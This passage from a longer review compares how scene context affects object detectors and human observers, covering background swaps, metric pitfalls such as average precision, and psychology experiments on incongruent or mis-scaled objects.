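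The figures for natural backgrounds also depend on the method of averaging, which weights each result by how much of the compatibility scale it covers. In the second test, the most compatible fifth of the pairs covered 0.04 to 0.74, about three-fifths of the whole range. If the single-object test had a similar spread, a minority of very compatible backgrounds dominated its average.

Zlotnikov and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing and grouping the backgrounds. The first used the overlap in spelling between short descriptions of the object and the scene. Spelling has nothing to do with how either looks, so the choice was effectively random, and misses rose by 40% to 126%. The second used how often the object and scene occur together, without correcting for how common each one is, and the change in misses ranged from a 15% fall to a 23% rise. Random new backgrounds therefore made every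 detector miss more objects, but the size and occasionally the direction of the effect depended on the choice of backgrounds.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues' more specialised seal detector lost much less, missing only 6.4% of its composites. They also tried the opposite test, replacing the seals with generated ice or water. All detections disappeared in 36 of 44 photographs, so the detector rarely reported a seal from the scenery alone. It had learned a single class from drone photographs of one bay, where the same ice appears with and without seals, so the background may have provided little useful information.

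The 6.4% figure from the seal test may understate the effect of a new background for two reasons. The test used only the 44 of 76 test photographs in which the detector had already found a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40. The cut-outs also included three extra pixels around each seal, so they may have kept a thin rim of the original ice.

### Lost candidates and lowered scores

Zlotnikov and colleagues distinguish missing boxes from low-scoring ones by counting a box as a candidate if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5 and its score is at least 0.01. In the least compatible fifth of composites, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5%. For objects that had a candidate both before and after the change, the candidate's score fell by only 3.3% on average.

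| Compatibility (NPMI) | Objects with a candidate | Score of surviving candidates |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

When researchers lowered the detector's confidence threshold almost to zero, it found only some of the objects it had missed. They concluded that an unsuitable background mainly stops the detector from forming candidate detections.

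However, the comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out the objects whose scores fell furthest. Suppose ten objects each score 0.80, and on a new background eight score 0.78 and two score 0.005. By these measures, 20% of the candidates have vanished and scores have dropped by 2.5%. But all ten boxes are still there with lower scores, and their average score has fallen by 22%.

Settling this would require looking inside the detector, as Miller and colleagues did for ordinary misses. In Faster R-CNN, 58% of missed COCO objects had a well-placed box that the detector had scored as background, and only 20% had no suitable proposal. In RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, the figures were 78% and 6%. When both detectors were tested on images from robots exploring an underground course, after training on similar images, boxes scored as background accounted for 83% of misses in Faster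 R-CNN and 95% in RetinaNet.

These results are compatible with those of Zlotnikov and colleagues, because Miller and colleagues did not swap any backgrounds and counted a score below 0.3 as a failure, a much higher threshold than 0.01. But they show that a detector often forms a good box internally and then discards it. "Candidate loss" is therefore safest as a description of the output, which contains no usable box. It remains unclear whether the new background prevents the box from forming or pushes its score close to zero. If it lowers the score, some of the lost objects may be recoverable from inside the network, like the lost answers in ViT-B/16.

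### Pasted edges and mismatched light

Pasting an object also leaves traces that a model may detect. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) reports that the edges of pasted objects look like minor flaws to a person but badly harm a detector trained on such images. Training on copies of the same scenes with several kinds of blending raised the detector's average precision by 8 points. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) lists three changes that random pasting may introduce together: an unsuitable context, the wrong lighting and blending flaws. Both papers concern training, but the same three changes apply when composites are used only for testing.

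Zlotnikov and colleagues softened the edges of their cut-outs and adjusted the brightness by up to 15% to match the new scene. They also repeated the experiment with five levels of blending, from raw pasting to heavy smoothing. The size of the effect varied, but misses followed much the same pattern across the compatibility scale each time.

The candidate figures provide a better check. Composites in the middle fifth also have pasted edges, but they lost only 3.6% of their candidates, compared with 22.5% in the least compatible fifth. Pasting alone therefore seems to have little effect, though the effect could be larger in some scenes than in others. An object from a bright beach may look wrong in a dim corridor even after a 15% adjustment, and poor lighting matches may be more common where the object and scene rarely occur together.

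### Changes to the object itself

Rotating or shrinking an object produced some of the largest increases in misses, but neither change tests context alone. Shrinking also removes detail. Enlarging an object changes its familiar size without removing detail, and it reduced misses by 9%. The number of pixels therefore seems to matter more to these detectors than whether the size is plausible.

The rotation results call for similar caution, because the detectors may have reacted to the changed shape of the object rather than to its poor fit with the background. Turning objects upside down hurt detection less than turning them by 45 or 90 degrees, although an upside-down horse fits its field no better than one on its side. A half turn keeps vertical lines vertical and horizontal lines horizontal, unlike the smaller turns.

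Moving an object within its photograph is a much cleaner test, since it keeps both the scene and the object's size and orientation. Misses rose by 16% on average, with almost no change for YOLO26M and a rise of 41% for Faster R-CNN. An average over positions can hide frequent misses at particular ones. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), researchers used an image generator to insert objects at random places on a street. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in certain parts of the image, even when every inserted object was a robot. The locations of these clusters varied from scene to scene.

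### The peak at middling compatibility

In ContextShift, detectors did best in the middle of the compatibility scale, where the object and scene occur together about as often as chance predicts, rather than in the object's most typical scenes. The same peak appeared in unedited photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues scored 36,335 objects in the COCO photographs for compatibility with their actual scenes and divided them into fifths. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible fifth than in the middle one.

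They suggest that a very familiar scene creates narrow expectations about lighting, size and position, which a pasted object fails to meet. This is possible for composites, but it is a poor explanation for unedited photographs, where the object really was in the scene and was naturally lit.

A simpler explanation is that the fifths contain different objects. NPMI gives high scores only to fairly rare classes. Suppose a scene type makes up one photograph in 365 and always contains a certain object. The score is only 0.12 if that object appears in half of all photographs, but 0.78 if it appears in 1% of them. Classes that appear almost everywhere, such as people, therefore score near zero, while classes tied to a few places score highest. If detectors find people more easily than sinks, performance will peak in the middle even if the scene has no effect. Object size could distort the comparison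 in the same way, because some classes are usually small in photographs.

The composites reduce this problem, since each object appears on backgrounds from across the scale. They don't remove it, because a common class can't reach the highest scores on any background. A stronger test would compare the same objects at every level, one class at a time.

When Zlotnikov and colleagues used uncorrected co-occurrence, the drop at the compatible end also disappeared, and average precision rose with compatibility before levelling off. Bersch and colleagues' classifiers did worst at intermediate distances under some measures, which is nearly the opposite of the ContextShift pattern. The evidence for harm from an unsuitable context is stronger, because Gairola and colleagues found it with a separate measure based on neighbouring objects. The harm from a highly suitable context could still be due to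 differences between the objects.

### How average precision hides the misses

Average precision combines misses and false reports, so a fall in one can cancel a rise in the other. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual calculation, which includes a smoothing step that gives each level of recall the best precision reached at that level or any higher one.

Average precision can rise slightly even when a detector misses three times as many objects. Suppose a set of photographs contains ten objects. On the original backgrounds, the detector finds nine of them but also makes three false reports, all with higher confidence than the correct boxes. The best precision at or above each recall level up to 0.9 is 9/12 = 0.75, so average precision is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. On new backgrounds, the detector finds seven objects and makes no false reports, so average precision is 0.7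 × 1.0 = 0.70.

YOLO26M came close to this on the natural backgrounds. Its misses rose by 159%, its false reports fell by 48%, and it kept 93% of its average precision. The low starting miss rate also limits the effect on the score. Going from 12 to 32 misses per hundred objects is a rise of 167%, but the number of objects found falls by only 23%, from 88 to 68.

*One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) shows three sets of detections for one photograph that have the same average precision but quite different faults. It proposes a replacement that adds up misses, false reports and errors in box placement, then divides by the total number of correct boxes, false reports and misses. Even this measure would barely change in the ten-object example, falling from 4/13 = 0.31 to 3/10 = 0.30 if every box is perfectly placed. The paper also splits the measure into components,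 and the recall component does reveal the problem, because the share of missed objects rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

Average precision can also rank detectors misleadingly. In the ContextShift test that used all the photographs, misses rose by 27% for Deformable DETR and 72% for Faster R-CNN, yet Deformable DETR kept slightly less of its average precision (75%, against 78% for Faster R-CNN). YOLO26M's misses rose by 24%, about as much as Deformable DETR's, but it kept 92% of its average precision.

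## How does the scene affect a person looking for an object?

A person with plenty of time to look at a photograph will rarely overlook a sofa just because it is in the street. Psychologists therefore test the effect of the scene by showing the picture for a fraction of a second or by limiting the search time. Under these conditions, people do miss objects in unsuitable settings. In a study that tested both people and detectors, people also missed objects that were far too large for the scene, but the wrong size did not hurt the detectors' performance.

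### Line drawings seen for 150 milliseconds

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, tested 96 students on 247 line drawings, made by laying 42 objects over 17 backgrounds such as a kitchen, a farm and a street. The student read the name of an object, looked at a fixation point and then saw the scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move to a second place. Random lines then masked the picture, and a dot among them marked a spot where an object had been. The student said whether the named object had been at that spot, and half the time it had.

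Some objects broke at least one of Biederman's five relations between an object and its scene. For example, a fire hydrant might be in a kitchen or be larger than a building. The students missed 45.0% of these objects, compared with 24.9% of the objects that fitted their scenes.

Miss rates alone can't show that the objects were harder to see, because a cautious person who often answers "no" will also miss more. Psychologists therefore use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It combines the hit rate, the share of present objects that the observer reports, with the false alarm rate, the share of trials without the object on which the observer reports it anyway:

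d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An observer who is guessing has a d′ of 0, while one with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A more cautious observer with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms also has a d′ of 2, since z(2.3%) is about −2. The cautious observer misses about three times as many objects but is just as good at telling whether an object is present.

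The students' d′ fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 for objects that broke one, two and three relations. The table gives the figures for single relations, adjusted for the object's size, its distance from the fixation point and how far neighbouring lines obscured it.

| Relation broken | Example | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | A fire hydrant on the pavement | 1.70 |
| Blocking the background | A building shows through the hydrant | 1.77 |
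| Likelihood | The hydrant is in a kitchen | 1.42 |
| Support | The hydrant floats in the air | 1.24 |
| Position | The hydrant is on top of a mailbox | 1.05 |
| Size | The hydrant is larger than a building | 0.61 |

Wrong size hurt performance by far the most. Putting an object in the wrong part of its usual scene hurt performance at least as much as putting it in the wrong scene, so the students were using more than the type of scene. In a second experiment, 48 people knew in advance which object to judge and where it would appear, and only had to say whether anything was wrong with it. They noticed 88% of the violations from the same 150-millisecond view, with 10.3% false alarms.

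An out-of-place object did not make people miss the other objects in the scene. When a sofa floated above a street, for example, people found the sofa harder to detect, but not the fire hydrant on the pavement. In contrast, the detectors that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested sometimes stopped detecting a cup or a book after an elephant appeared elsewhere in the room. The two studies used different pictures and tasks, but they suggest that an out-of-place object affects people and detectors in different ways as well as to different degrees.

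### Naming objects in photographs

Line drawings lack colour and texture, and hearing the object's name beforehand may influence the answer. *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) describes experiments by Davenport and Mary Potter, first published in 2004, that avoided both problems. They pasted one large foreground object into each of 28 colour photographs, then made incongruent versions by swapping objects between pairs of scenes. For example, they swapped the sofa in a living room with the zebra on an African plain. Twelve people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, then saw a mask of jumbled picture fragments and typed the object's name.

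Participants correctly named 82% of the objects in congruent scenes and 68% in incongruent ones. The object also affected how well people recognized the background. Another twelve people named the background correctly 70% of the time when the object in front was congruent and 54% when it was incongruent.

People named 91% of the objects correctly on a plain white background, 9 points more than in a congruent scene. Davenport suggests that this is because a lone object has a clearer outline. The 14-point difference between congruent and incongruent scenes therefore shows that an incongruent scene is worse than a congruent one, but not that a congruent scene makes an object easier to recognise than no scene does.

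Some of the difference might come from colour and shape instead of meaning. A priest's robes match the walls and ornaments of a church, for example, but not a football field. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, first repeated the experiment in Italian with the original pictures and found a larger loss, from 77.4% to 56.0%. They then made 56 new pictures in shades of grey, using pairs of objects with similar shapes. A street lamp and a living-room lamp, for instance, each appeared in a street and in a living room. Accuracy was 63.0% in congruent scenes and 49.7% in incongruent ones, so a loss of 13 points remained. It is unclear how much of the reduction from 21 points is due to removing the colour and shape cues, because the objects and scenes were also different. (Other researchers have since shown both sets of pictures to models.)

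Neighbouring objects also affect how well people recognise an object. Davenport (2007) put two objects in each scene and found that people named them more accurately when both belonged to the same kind of setting, whether or not that setting matched the background.

### Expectations of place and size

The usual explanation is that a person first forms a fast impression of the whole scene, often called its gist. People can tell a kitchen from a street within about a tenth of a second, before examining most of the objects there. That impression brings to mind the objects that such places usually contain, where they tend to be and how large they look beside other things. Some objects are especially useful for locating others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Scene Perception* calls these anchor objects and gives the example of a shower, which helps a person find the shampoo.

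Munneke and colleagues tested whether the background affects people only when they pay attention to it. In two further experiments, with 32 people in all, they sometimes marked the object's location with a small cross just before the picture or a red rectangle within it. Overall, accuracy was 54.3% with congruent scenes and 47.6% with incongruent ones, and they found no sign that marking the location changed the size of this drop. They conclude that the effect comes mainly from the coarse layout of the scene, which people can take in with little attention.

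Davenport summarises a model, proposed by the neuroscientist Moshe Bar in 2004, of how such an impression could affect recognition. In the model, a blurred version of the whole picture suggests which objects are likely, while a blurred version of the object's shape suggests a few candidates. The brain settles on an object that both support.

In Davenport's probabilistic account, a person needs more visual evidence to recognise an unlikely object. Suppose a viewer glimpses an igloo that could be mistaken for a white shed. On a farm, the odds might start at 50 to 1 against an igloo. If the first glimpse favours an igloo by 10 to 1, the odds are still 5 to 1 against, and the viewer reports a shed. A second, equally informative glimpse raises the combined evidence to 100 to 1, and the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of an igloo. In the Arctic, where the odds might start even, the first glimpse would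 be enough. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a context effect can be large at 80 milliseconds and disappear when people have time to look.

Expectations also guide where people look. People searching a bathroom for a toothbrush tend to look towards the sink, and have more trouble finding one on the rug. Once they notice an out-of-place object, they often look at it for longer and remember it better, perhaps because it is the most interesting thing in the picture.

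### Does the scene change what people see, or only what they guess?

Biederman and colleagues considered whether the students were simply guessing from the scene, as somebody might guess that a vague animal shape on a farm was a pig. The students made slightly more false alarms, by 2.7 percentage points, when the marked object broke a relation. They should have made fewer if they had answered "no" whenever something looked odd.

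The psychologists Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson objected in 1998 that the object's name could also bias the answer. People are more likely to answer "yes" to "sofa" after seeing a living room than after seeing a street, whether or not there was a sofa. Biederman and colleagues had combined the false alarms for likely and unlikely names, which can make a bias look like a difference in perception.

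For example, suppose a viewer has 80% hits and 30% false alarms for likely objects, and 65% hits and 16% false alarms for unlikely ones. Both pairs give a d′ of about 1.4, so the viewer sees both kinds equally well. Using the average false alarm rate of 23% for both kinds instead gives a d′ of 1.6 for likely objects and 1.1 for unlikely ones. When Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment and kept the two rates separate, the advantage for likely objects disappeared. It was also absent when people had to choose between two objects that were equally likely in the scene.

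The objection is strongest for objects in the wrong kind of scene. It explains the effects of position and size less well, because "fire hydrant" is a likely answer for a street scene even if the hydrant is enormous. Wrongly sized objects also produced more false alarms than normal ones (27% against 16%), as we would expect if people found them hard to identify.

Davenport answers that the naming experiments didn't give people a name to accept or reject, and that people almost never typed the name of the object that would have suited the scene. In the first experiment, they did so once in 168 trials where the object didn't fit the scene. That rules out guessing from the background alone, but people could still have guessed from the background together with a partly seen shape.

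To test for such guessing, she showed 16 people the object and the background one after the other, with a half-second gap. If people were using the background to guess the object, it should still have helped. They named 64% of the objects correctly with a congruent background and 63% with an incongruent one. Another 16 people, who saw the object and background together, scored 65% and 57%. This supports the idea that the background affects perception, but it is not conclusive, because people may forget a half-seen shape during the gap. The effect also disappeared in the combined pictures when a patch of coloured noise came first, which neither explanation predicts.

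Later work has not settled the dispute. *Scene inversion impairs activation of scene-object semantic bias* treats the scene as a source of bias that makes people accept likely objects and reject unlikely ones. *Do Semantically Consistent Scenes Sharpen Perceived Object Representations Across Different Cultures?* asked people how sharp objects looked, which is closer to perception than naming them. Objects looked sharper in congruent scenes to Malaysian-Chinese participants, but not to White-British ones. In two online experiments with 300 people, *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* found that people perceived congruent objects less well, the opposite of the usual effect, even in a task designed to exclude bias. One theory predicts this result because it holds that the brain devotes less processing to what it already expects.

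The scene probably influences both what people perceive and what they guess, in proportions that vary with the task. This distinction matters less for comparing people with detectors than it does to psychologists, because a person who guesses from the scene is also using context.

### Targets three to four times too large

Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017), in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, gave people a full second to search, long enough to move their eyes. Sixty students each viewed 42 computer-rendered scenes and looked for a named object, such as a toothbrush or a parking meter. Half of the images contained it. Of the 21 that did, each student saw seven of each kind:

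- **Normal.** The object had its usual size for the scene.
- **Mis-scaled.** The object was three to four times too large, in the same place, and the rest of the scene was unchanged.
- **Control.** The researchers enlarged the whole image and cropped it, so the object was as large on the screen as a mis-scaled one but matched its surroundings.

The researchers did not warn the students that some objects would be the wrong size. Larger targets are normally easier to find, but detectability (d′) fell from 2.09 for normal objects to 1.68 for mis-scaled ones. The students detected objects almost perfectly in the control images, where the objects were as large on the screen as the mis-scaled ones. They must therefore have missed the giant objects because of their size relative to the rest of the scene.

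Even when eye tracking showed that the students' gaze had come within two degrees of the object, they missed 24% of the mis-scaled objects and 12% of the normal ones, so they were not simply looking in the wrong places. The researchers also showed the enlarged objects on a plain grey background to 105 other people. For 30 of the 42, more than 80% of viewers gave the correct name. With only those 30 included, the students missed 29% of the mis-scaled objects and 16% of the normal ones, so poor rendering does not explain the result either.

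It is less certain that the students failed to see the giant objects. The normal and mis-scaled conditions used the same scenes without a target, so they had the same false alarm rate, and the fall in d′ comes entirely from a lower hit rate. A student who noticed a broom-sized toothbrush but decided it could not be the target would get the same score as one who never recognised it. A stronger test would include giant look-alikes in the scenes without a target, which would give the mis-scaled condition its own false alarm rate.

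The loss shrank in the last block of trials, as the students got used to the odd sizes. In a later talk, *Visual Search*, Eckstein (2020) also presented brain scans in which activity fell in one visual area, but not in the earliest one, as an object became too large for its scene. Relative size therefore affects visual processing, though the scans don't show that this effect causes the misses.

### Detectors on the same scenes

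Eckstein and colleagues tested the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLO and R-FCN for the same weakness. The detectors had learned only three of the 14 kinds of target (toothbrush, parking meter and computer mouse), so the test used 12 images from the human experiment and 31 additional scenes. Enlarging the objects did not lower the probabilities the detectors gave them.

The detectors' insensitivity to size could also cause errors. In one photograph, Faster R-CNN assigned a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near a person's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times as large as the hand. Sixty more people viewed this and nine other photographs for one second each, with a box around the object to be judged, and rarely made such mistakes. Five of the ten photographs contained no target, and the researchers had chosen those to illustrate the detector's errors, so the test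 doesn't measure how often the detector makes them.

The comparison of misses was also easier for the detectors than for the students, because the researchers took the highest probability from any box that overlapped the target, without requiring it to pass a threshold. The control images showed that an unlikely size made a target harder for people to find, but the researchers report no detector results for those images. Detectors could have the same difficulty, hidden by the extra pixels that a larger object supplies.

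Tests on newer detectors gave similar results but don't settle this question. Eckstein reported that YOLOv3 did worse when objects were too small for the scene but not when they were too large. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that the five detectors they tested also missed slightly fewer objects after enlargement. Neither result separates the effect of a larger object's extra pixels from the effect of its unlikely size.

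People used context more than the detectors did in this experiment, and as a result they missed about one in eight of the targets they had looked straight at. Eckstein and colleagues regard these misses as a side effect of a useful habit. Somebody looking for a toothbrush can dismiss a broom immediately because toothbrushes are rarely that large. They suggest that expected sizes could also help detectors avoid false reports, but that people probably benefit more. Human vision is sharp only near the point of gaze, so a person has to judge most of the scene from blurred and crowded shapes, many of which could be mistaken for the target.

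## Do people or models depend more on context when both see the same images?

The answer depends on the viewing time and the model. With unlimited viewing time, people lose very little accuracy when they see an object in its full surroundings instead of on its own. When they see the photograph for a twentieth of a second, they lose more than a good classifier does. When people saw composites for a fifth of a second, an unsuitable background reduced their accuracy more than a standard detector's, but less than that of two models designed to use context. Almost all of these experiments test whether an observer can name an object, so they are weak evidence about whether people or models are more likely to overlook it.

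### Naming an object from its background

One way to measure the use of context is to remove the object and ask what it was. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, made two versions of ImageNet photographs. One kept only the rectangle around the object, and the other blacked out that rectangle. They trained a separate copy of AlexNet, an early deep classifier, on each version. To compare the models with people, they merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones. Volunteers who knew these classes spent about two minutes on each image and gave five guesses.

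| Part of the photograph | People, first guess | AlexNet, first guess | People, five guesses | AlexNet, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 81.3% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| Background only | 18.4% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 73.8% |

AlexNet's lead over people on backgrounds is far too large to be sampling error. People's lead on objects is less certain because they judged only 256 images, so their 6-point lead amounts to about 15 images. AlexNet's scores come from 50,000 images.

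Zhu and colleagues conclude that people classify mainly by the object and that networks put more emphasis on context. But their main result shows how much a network can learn from backgrounds, not how much an ordinary network uses them. AlexNet had trained on 289,031 photographs with the object blacked out, while the volunteers had presumably never practised on any. When tested on the same backgrounds across the original 1,000 classes, a copy of AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs named 3.8% of the missing objects. The copy trained on backgrounds named 14.4%, and random guessing would get 0.1%.

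When the ordinary copy saw only the object, its accuracy fell from 58.2% to 50.7%. It therefore got some help from the background but relied mostly on the object, as people do. The black rectangle showed the position, size and rough proportions of the missing object, so the "background only" images still contained some information about it.

### Objects in the wrong scene

In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) tested VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, on the photographs used in the experiments by Davenport and Potter and by Munneke and colleagues. Each of the 40 pairs showed the same object in a congruent and an incongruent scene, such as a hatchet in a forest and in a supermarket. VGG-16's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower in the incongruent scenes, or 20 points lower when any of its five best guesses counted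 as correct. People's accuracy had been 14 points lower in Davenport and Potter's experiment and 13 points lower in the one by Munneke and colleagues.

Jacob and colleagues conclude that networks are more susceptible to context than people. They caution that the difference is hard to test statistically, because the human results vary from person to person and the network's vary from scene to scene. The comparison is also uncertain because people's losses vary between experiments. The Italian repeat of the first experiment gave a loss of 21 points, about the same as VGG-16's loss with five guesses. VGG-16 also labels the whole picture, so it can be marked wrong for naming something on the supermarket shelves, whereas the people knew that they had to name the object in front.

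VGG-16 is also an old and fairly shallow network. In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (2020), Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues tested whether more layers reduce the effect of the background. They pasted objects onto white, congruent and incongruent backgrounds. Forty people saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, then a mask, and chose the object's name from a list of 27. Seven ResNet networks, with 6 to 152 layers, classified the same objects on the same kinds of background.

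People and networks all did worse with incongruent backgrounds than with congruent ones. The gap was largest for the 6-layer network and shrank as the networks got deeper. People did best with plain white backgrounds, so even a congruent scene hindered them when images were shown for 32 milliseconds. The networks did at least as well with a congruent scene as with white, and the 6-layer network did better, which suggests that it used the scene as evidence for the object.

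Tests that added noise to parts of the pictures supported this explanation. Noise on the object reduced the networks' accuracy modestly when the background was congruent, but severely when it was incongruent. Noise on an incongruent background raised their accuracy.

Seijdel and colleagues suggest that the extra layers help a network select the features that belong to the object. They compare this with the repeated processing the brain does when it has more time. Two results fit this comparison. A network that passes information through some of its layers repeatedly behaved much like a very deep one, and the background matters little to people when no mask follows these pictures. But the networks were tested on larger objects in the centre of the image, while people saw smaller ones in any of nine positions. We can therefore compare the pattern of results between networks and people, but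 not the size of their drops in performance.

### Small objects and impossible scenes

People gain most from context when the object is small. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) ran ten online experiments with 80 people in each, using objects from 2,259 COCO photographs. A box first marked where the object would appear, so nobody had to search for it. In most experiments, the image then appeared for 200 milliseconds and the person typed one word.

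When people could see only the contents of the box, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. The smallest were about one degree of visual angle across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and the largest were about eight degrees across. Showing the rest of the photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but by only 1.1 for the largest.

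Further tests changed the surroundings to find out which information people used:

- **Blur.** Moderate blurring of the surroundings did no harm, but very heavy blurring removed the whole benefit.
- **Arrangement.** Cutting the photograph into four pieces and shuffling them made no difference, while shuffling 16 pieces reduced accuracy.
- **Texture.** A texture with similar simple visual statistics but no recognisable content did not help, and slightly lowered accuracy.

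People therefore used a coarse impression of real things in roughly their real places, much as theories of scene gist predict.

Zhang and colleagues gave the detector YOLOv3 the same task, adapting it to receive the object's location as well. It averaged 26% correct in the basic test of object size and context, while people averaged 58%. The surroundings of small objects helped people most but helped YOLOv3 little. CATNet, which the researchers designed to combine an object with its surroundings, was 2.5 times as accurate on the smallest objects when it had their surroundings, about half the human gain.

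Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, broke the normal rules of a scene one at a time. They rendered 15,773 images of household rooms and tested 400 people per experiment, again marking a location and showing each image for 200 milliseconds. In some images, the object floated 25 centimetres above its usual place. In others, it was somewhere unlikely, as with a microwave in a bathroom, or two to four times its normal size. Each change made people less accurate. When a small object was both floating and in an unlikely place, people did much worse than when they saw it on plain grey.

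The result for size agrees with Eckstein and colleagues' finding that people often miss giant targets. It also weakens the alternative explanation that people notice those targets but reject them, because Bomatter and colleagues showed people where to look and had them type an answer, without giving them a target to accept or reject.

Bomatter and colleagues also tested several models on composites whose objects people had named in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each observer lost when the background changed from congruent to incongruent. CRTNet is another model the researchers designed to use context.

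| Width of object (degrees) | People | Faster R-CNN | CATNet | CRTNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 12.9 | 5.0 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| 1.75–2.25 | 26.3 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| 3.5–4.5 | 27.2 | 14.2 | 46.7 | 36.2 |
| 7–9 | 11.7 | 9.3 | 31.3 | 21.3 |

People lost more accuracy than Faster R-CNN at every object size and less than either of the models designed to use context. Faster R-CNN had less accuracy to lose, since it named only 10.9% of the smallest objects even on congruent backgrounds. But it also lost a smaller share of its accuracy at every size, such as 26% for objects two degrees wide, compared with 54% for people. For the largest objects, the difference between people and Faster R-CNN is within the margin of error.

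The researchers gave Faster R-CNN the correct box, which was an important advantage because it could then mislabel an object but not overlook one. In ContextShift, an unsuitable background mostly left detectors with no usable box, so this experiment removes the kind of failure that matters most for detectors.

### How viewing time changes the result

In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, Kul and Wills (2026) tested people on pictures from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects deliberately photographed from odd angles and in odd places. Half of the pictures showed the full photograph and half showed only the region around the object. One group of 25 people saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and another 25 looked for as long as they liked. Both groups typed the name of the object that stood out. The best model tested was CoCa,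 a classifier trained on pairs of images and text.

| Observer | Object only | Full photograph | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 96% | 94% | 2 |
| People, 50 milliseconds | 83% | 71% | 12 |
| CoCa | 75% | 70% | 5 |

Kul and Wills write that people lost less accuracy than the models when objects appeared in full photographs instead of in isolation. For CoCa, this is true only if people have unlimited time. At 50 milliseconds, people lost more than twice as much accuracy as CoCa, and their clear lead on isolated objects shrank to a virtual tie on full photographs. The claim may still be right for the older networks in the study. In earlier work on ObjectNet, removing the background raised the accuracy of convolutional networks by 20% to 30%.

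Kul and Wills chose the 50-millisecond view because it probably limits the brain to a single forward pass, like the networks'. By that standard, the brief view is the fairer comparison, and its results contradict their summary. The unlimited view is more relevant to whether somebody studying a photograph would recognise what is in it.

The mask matters as well as the exposure time. Zhang and colleagues found that people did about as well after 50 milliseconds as after 200 when no mask followed, presumably because the brain keeps processing the image after it disappears. A mask after 50 or 100 milliseconds weakened the benefit of a full scene but did not affect how well people named an object shown alone. This suggests that combining an object with its scene takes longer than recognising an easy object alone. But seeing the surroundings for only 25 milliseconds, just before the object appeared,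 was enough to help.

Even people's small loss of accuracy without a time limit is hard to interpret, because they were already close to a perfect score. Their error rate rose by half, from 4% to 6%, while CoCa's rose by a fifth, from 25% to 30%. By this measure, people depended on the full photograph more than CoCa did. The ratio for people is imprecise because the percentages are small and rounded, but we can't conclude from the 2-point loss alone that people depend less on context.

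These losses also have several causes. Kul and Wills judged 43.7% of the full photographs to be incongruent (such as a plate on a bed), 37.8% neutral and 18.5% congruent. Full photographs also contain other objects that might stand out more than the intended one, whereas cropping makes clear which object to name. Some of the 12-point loss therefore comes from clutter and would occur even if every object were in its usual place.

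Some errors did seem to come from the scene. When people saw an image for 50 milliseconds, they often called a helmet a ball, bowl, mug or plate. Kul and Wills suggest that a kitchen-like background encouraged some of these answers, because a helmet is round and smooth like the things people expect in a kitchen.

### Models that combine images and language

Scenes can help observers as well as mislead them, but older models seem to benefit less than people do from a suitable scene. *VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior* (Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh, 2026) studied this benefit with computer-rendered indoor scenes. Its preprint, *Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?*, describes a comparison of normal scenes with scrambled versions that kept the image's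 overall mix of coarse and fine patterns but left nothing recognisable. People recognised objects better in the normal scenes, especially when the object was partly hidden, crowded by others or seen from an unusual angle.

Convolutional networks and ordinary transformer classifiers did not show this benefit. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, came closer to people. They matched people best when they chose an answer by comparing the image with written descriptions. The researchers conclude that a model needs knowledge of categories and meanings to use a scene as people do.

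Seijdel and colleagues' networks seemed to use congruent backgrounds without any training on language, so language may not be essential. But the two studies used different comparisons, since one replaced the scene with a scrambled version and the other with plain white. The rendered rooms may also have looked too different from the networks' training photographs for the networks to use what they had learned about scenes.

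Context can help one vision-language model and hurt another. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, asked two models to identify 2,392 objects, first in the full photograph and then on plain grey. Removing the background raised LLaVA's accuracy from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. The models chose each answer from eight names, and the seven wrong ones were objects typical of other kinds of scene. InternVL could therefore have got some answers right by recognising a kitchen, for example, and choosing the only kitchen object on the list.

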